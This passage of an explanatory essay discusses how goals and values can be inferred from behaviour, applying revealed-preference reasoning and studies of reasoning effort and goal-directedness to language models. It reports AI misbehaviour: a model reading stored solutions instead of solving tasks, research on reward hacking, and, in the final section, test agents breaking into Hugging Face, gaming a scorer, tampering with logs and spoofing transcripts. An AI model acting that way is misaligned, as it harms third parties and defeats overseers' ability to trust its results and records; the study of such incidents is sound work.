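| Learned action, with no stored value | Opening the book after dinner has become a habit | What followed when she opened it before |

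Conditioning and learned action rely on the same history, but an observer can tell them apart by changing the circumstances. The rats in Parkinson's study pressed a lever to get the cue, which had previously come without any pressing. If the student joins an evening class or borrows a harder textbook, she is finding new ways to study statistics, which a habit of opening one book after dinner wouldn't explain. If she stops as soon as she goes home for the holidays, habit is the better explanation.

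Conditioning and de Font-Reaulx's view lead to different predictions about the clerical error. If past praise has conditioned her to value statistics for itself, learning that she hadn't earned the praise should make little difference, just as sickness didn't stop the rats. But if the praise was evidence, as on de Font-Reaulx's view, she should revise her opinion.

Circularity returns most easily for goals. The observer can test how much statistics she knows, but unless she told him in advance how much she wanted to know, he learns that only when she stops. Her history of marks and praise is the best evidence in the table that doesn't depend on her choices or her word, because other people produced it and often recorded it. An interview is the only direct way to find out what she thinks the work is for, though she may be wrong about that.

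Even a complete history would not tell the student's observers how much she valued statistics, though it might show that she came to value it at school and that she valued it before this exam. In the mouse example, a reward of 2 for the cheese would have doubled the value of the sound, but the record of sounds and cheese would have looked the same.

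## What can behaviour and reasoning effort show about an artificial agent's goals?

Some computer scientists want machines to infer what people value from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't establish what a person values, however much of it the machine sees. The proof doesn't depend on who is watching whom, so it also applies to a person watching a machine.

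Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. Its planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the agent when p(R) = π, where π is what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Suppose a program can either answer a maths question at once or reason about it first, and it always reasons first. Each row of this table fits its behaviour:

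| Planner | Reward for reasoning first | Reward for answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Reasons first, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The first planner maximises its reward. The second minimises the opposite reward, so it behaves the same way. The third ignores rewards, so its behaviour would fit any other reward values equally well.

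Watching the program in new situations wouldn't help, because its predicted behaviour stays the same if we reverse every reward and swap the first planner for the second. Similarly, if the shopper's purchases fit a ranking on which she always buys the best basket she can afford, they also fit the reverse ranking, on which she always buys the worst. The observer who used a £2 reward to separate Nina's values from her costs had already assumed that she was trying to do well by her own standards.

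Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing a planner and its reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The planner that ignores rewards is simpler than most, since describing it takes little more than a description of the behaviour. In another very simple pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. On that description the agent never makes a mistake, but only in the empty sense in which everyone always does what they prefer.

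A description of a real person that most of us would accept is probably longer than any of these, because it has to record which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the acceptable description was the shortest. They assume a language that can briefly express operations like reversing a reward, as ordinary languages can.

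### Which assumptions help?

An observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which say what the agent is likely to want or how well it is likely to plan. A common one is that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's reward, so it chooses better actions more often. Under this assumption, if a program reasons first 73% of the time, its reward for doing so must be about 1 higher than its reward for not doing so. This rules out both the planner that seeks the lower reward and the one that ignores rewards. But the assumption treats mistakes as random, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time will seem to like the result.

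Assuming something about the reward also helps. If the observer assumes that the program's goal is to answer correctly, he can check whether it reasons before answering only on questions where reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. The student's observers similarly assume that she isn't trying to fail.

The observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would settle the question if the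 variables in the code mean what their names suggest, but the variables inside a brain or a large language model have no names.

In practice, we could learn a lot about what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind, since people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. We form these assumptions by living among other people, so they may be less reliable when applied to a language model.

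### Who chooses a language model's effort?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation they use for this, and researchers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. A user can often set the effort to a level such as low, medium or high before the model sees the question.

Models tend to write more when solving problems that take people longer, which might suggest that they decide how hard to think as people do. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the user's effort setting affects this pattern. They gave two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family six kinds of problem, from sums to judgments about causes, at three effort settings.

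The setting had little effect, and on arithmetic the models wrote almost the same amount at every level. It mattered more for problems that needed longer reasoning, but reasoning length still varied much more between kinds of problem than between settings. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that the models learned in training how much to write about each kind of problem. Across the six kinds, the correlation between the models' average reasoning length and people's average response time was about 0.89 at all three levels. The models also wrote more about harder sums than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons, so the length of their reasoning partly reflected difficulty.

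The study covers only two models, both from one family, and its statistical tests of whether the setting changed how closely the models matched people were inconclusive. The setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, so the study can't show what a large change in that amount would do.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found larger effects in eight newer models. They looked at tasks that a model had solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not have improved the result. For such tasks in one programming set, the average cost of running GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as the setting went up. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. A cap on effort should make little difference to easy tasks, so Sun and colleagues describe the setting as more like a fixed multiplier than a cap.

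Both descriptions may be right for the models concerned, because developers produce effort levels in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to follow an instruction about effort, Qwen3 stops reasoning when a budget runs out, and Kimi K3 was penalised in training for exceeding a budget. The tasks also differed. Hu and Wang used short questions, while much of the extra cost in the programming tasks came from taking more steps. GPT-5.6-sol's average rose from 14.7 calls to 28.4, and it had to process a longer history each time.

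Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once at each level, so many of these reversals may be due to chance.

Higher effort also changed what the model did. Some of the programming tasks came with a project history that contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The model spent some of its extra tokens looking for an existing answer, so the higher token count was only partly a sign of harder work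 on the problem.

Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own effort level after reading the task, which is closer to the student's situation. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones in cost or accuracy. An agent that weighed effort against benefit should have done better, unless it couldn't tell from the description how hard a task would be.

### Why length is not a price

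In the effort equation, the agent weighs its own costs against its own benefits. But when a user sets a model's effort, she decides how much computation the answer is worth to her, and she pays for it and waits for the result. If the student chooses the highest setting when asking a model for help with a statistics problem, the length of the answer may be evidence that she cares about the problem, but it isn't evidence that the model does.

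Training can make a model's reasoning look like the solution to the equation. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for each correct answer during training and takes away 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens. If training works well, the model will stop at about the point where another 1,000 tokens would make a correct answer only 2 percentage points more likely. An observer could measure how the model's accuracy rises with length and work out the ratio of 0.02, but this would show how the developer weighed accuracy against length. The observer couldn't recover the developer's two numbers, because 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.2 would have produced the same model.

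The penalty could still belong to the model even though a developer chose it, just as the student's dislike of statistics is hers even though evolution and upbringing shaped it. But the student gives something up while she studies, if only a pleasant evening. After training, nobody takes points away from the model, and it doesn't obviously give anything up by writing another 1,000 tokens.

If an artificial agent had to divide a fixed number of tokens among several problems, using more on one would leave fewer for the rest. How it divided them might show which problems it ranked higher, given some assumption about how well it plans. An experimenter could also keep the user's setting fixed and vary what a correct answer achieves. As Guala argued about people, effort expresses a preference only if it responds to incentives. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Revealed Preferences*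 that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using the models' preferences as incentives, but this had no reliable effect.

In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting ten temperatures or twenty, and the models had to do the one they picked. The models were generally more inclined to pick the shorter version for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

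This resembles the experiments in which people chose between an easier and a harder task for equal pay, and like them, it doesn't show how strong the preference is. It is also unclear whether the models were avoiding a burden. They may have learned from human writing that people cut boring lists short. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so the usual aims of training don't easily explain the result, but the text the models learned from could still have influenced it. By "preference" the researchers mean only a disposition to choose, which leaves open whether tedium is unpleasant for a model.

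Low effort can also be a sign of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking by cutting the model's reasoning short and measuring how early in its reasoning the model can already get a high score.

### Separating beliefs from costs

Tony went to the wrong pizzeria because he had a false belief, and an observer who ignored the belief misread his preference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking a model for its beliefs separately. They gave models stylised medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer the decision.

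Suppose diagnosing a disease that is absent carries a loss of 1, and deferring carries a loss of 0.5. A model that gives the disease a 20% chance and assigns a loss of 2 to missing it should rule it out, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A model that gives the disease a 5% chance and assigns a loss of 6 to missing it should also rule it out, because the expected loss is 0.3. The second model assigns three times as much loss to missing a disease as the first, but an observer could learn this only by asking for their probabilities and watching more decisions. For example, the second model would defer if it also gave the disease a 20% chance.

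Yamin and colleagues looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions. As with Nina and Ruth, the choices reveal only the ratios between the costs. Combined with the stated probabilities, the fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%.

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions. A high match can also be easy to get. In some of the medical settings, models deferred almost every time, so a low cost of deferring explains nearly all their decisions but shows little about how they weigh one kind of error against the other.

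The researchers also used the fitted costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it adopted a different set of costs, then told the model to adopt that set. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. This kind of test can answer the charge of circularity because it uses the fitted costs to predict something new.

A second prediction failed. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the decisions would improve if the models had accurate probabilities, and then supplied them. This time the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Supplying the probabilities had also made the models behave as if deferring were worse than before. So correcting an agent's belief to isolate what it values may also change what it values. If someone told Tony that Vesuvio was open and he went there, we would normally assume that only his belief had changed.

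One of the models, GPT-5, was run at high and minimal levels of reasoning. Its stated costs matched 58% of its decisions at the high level and 24% at the minimal level, while the fitted costs matched 75% and 82%. More reasoning made the model's account of its decisions more accurate, but it did not make the decisions more consistent.

### Do values change with the amount of reasoning?

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone who knows about baking thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the friend asks how it tasted. The language model chooses one of eight replies. People who want to be both informative and kind often say something like "not amazing".

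The researchers used a mathematical model of polite speech, developed from studies of people, to infer what weights would explain the choices. One of these weights, φ, describes how the speaker wants to come across, from 0 (concerned only with being kind) to 1 (concerned only with being informative). Compared with systems with no reasoning, φ was on average 0.23 higher at a low level of reasoning and 0.21 higher at a medium level. The difference between low and medium was not significant.

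For Google and OpenAI, the systems with and without reasoning were different models, such as o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, so something other than reasoning may explain why the systems with a little reasoning appeared to care more about honesty. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium within the same model made no clear difference.

Instructions also changed the weights. When the researchers told models to make the listener feel good, φ fell sharply, and such instructions affected models more than they affect people. An observer who wants to know how much a model values honesty must therefore decide which instructions to give it, as well as how much reasoning to allow. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical model may also leave out goals that matter in a language model's choices, because the goals it includes come from research on people.

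### Consistent choices, unknown aims

An observer can test whether a model's choices fit any set of values before trying to identify which set. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes doing this with tests like the ones for the shopper. A researcher gives a model many imaginary budgets and prices, asks what it would buy, and checks the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The test requires no human judgement about which answers are right, and a language model can answer thousands of questions without getting bored or changing its tastes partway through.

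Andrews also discusses a measure of how inconsistent a set of choices is, based on how far the observer would have to shrink the budgets used in his comparisons to remove the contradiction. Each week, before and after the prices of coffee and bread swapped, the shopper spent £5 and turned down a basket that would have cost £4. If the observer counts a basket as rejected only when it cost less than £4, which is 80% of what she spent, the two purchases no longer conflict, so she scores 0.8. Consistent choices score 1.

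Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas, including food and risk, and outscored people in similar experiments. These scores are less impressive because having only two goods in each problem and relatively few budgets made the test easier to pass.

Andrews stresses that passing the test doesn't show which values a model has, or that those values are good. As with the shopper, many utility functions fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an agent trying to do as badly as possible by the opposite values would also pass.

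It is also unclear whether to test the consistency of the model or of a role it plays. Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing it within that role, because there is no reason to expect a forecaster's answers to agree with an investor's. He cites a study by Wen in which giving models specialist roles made their choices much less consistent. A person can play roles too, but we usually assume she has values of her own when she stops.

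Andrews suggests developers could also use the tests in training, by penalising inconsistent choices. A model trained this way might end up with a stable ranking it didn't have before. Its later consistency would be a good basis for predicting its choices, but poor evidence that its choices before training had expressed a stable ranking. Similarly, a shopper who comes to like coffee by buying it can look as if she always preferred it.

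### Unable or not trying?

A model that does a task badly may be unable to do better, or it may not be pursuing the task fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by comparing what a model does with what it can do. It defines goal-directedness as the model's willingness to use its abilities for a given goal.

Suppose a task requires looking up ten prices and adding them. In separate tests, a model looks up a price correctly 95% of the time and adds ten numbers correctly 99% of the time. If it used both abilities fully, and its errors were independent, it would get the total right about 59% of the time. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, its error rates on the separate steps don't explain the shortfall. The paper examined models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most were not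 fully goal-directed.

This is better than judging by results alone. The observers could do something similar by testing how well the student works on a single statistics problem and then checking whether her revision reflects that ability. But combining several abilities over a long task may itself be an ability that the separate tests would miss. The model with the prices, for example, might lose track of its list after the sixth price. The experimenters also supply the goal, so a low score shows that the model didn't fully pursue that goal, but not whether it was pursuing another.

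*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges the problem of ability and adds evidence from inside the model. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without making the task harder or easier, and its performance held up, but it also responded to irrelevant features that looked like goals. They then trained probes, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, and tested whether the probes could recover facts relevant to the goal before and after the model reasoned.

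This sort of evidence would tell the two versions of Alice apart, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. If a probe on Alice found two estimates of her chance of winning, one based on the cards and one based on Bob's confidence, we still wouldn't know which had led her to call. The researcher would have to change one estimate and see whether she still called.

### Inferring a motive from an attack

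In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had done it to steal solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. This was a natural inference from the target, since someone who breaks into a place that may hold the answers is probably looking for them.

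In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that pointed to a different motive. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive they reconstructed was a wish to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

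The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that could already cheat on every problem had little need for stolen solutions, but could have used information about what the scorer checked. Similarly, if the student already had the exam answers and then broke into her lecturer's office, an observer would suspect that she was looking for the marking scheme.

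The agents also left messages to each other and records of their reasoning, which are better evidence of their purpose than the break-in is. But noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If so, an investigator can't trust every record and has to check what the agents wrote against what they did.

Even if METR is right, understanding the scorer was probably a means to something else. The agents may have been seeking a high score, or training may have led them to investigate scorers whether or not it raised their score. In the experiments with rats, the animals kept pressing a lever for a cue after the reward it had signalled became worthless. To distinguish the two explanations in a similar way, a researcher could give similar agents a scorer that had already accepted their answers and see whether they kept investigating it.

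The agents may not all have had the same motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one that refused to take part. This agent wrote that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and might be trying to reach hidden records, and it called this malicious. Its behaviour matched its stated reason, which makes the reason more credible, but we can't tell from a single refusal whether it would have refused if the scheme had been its own.
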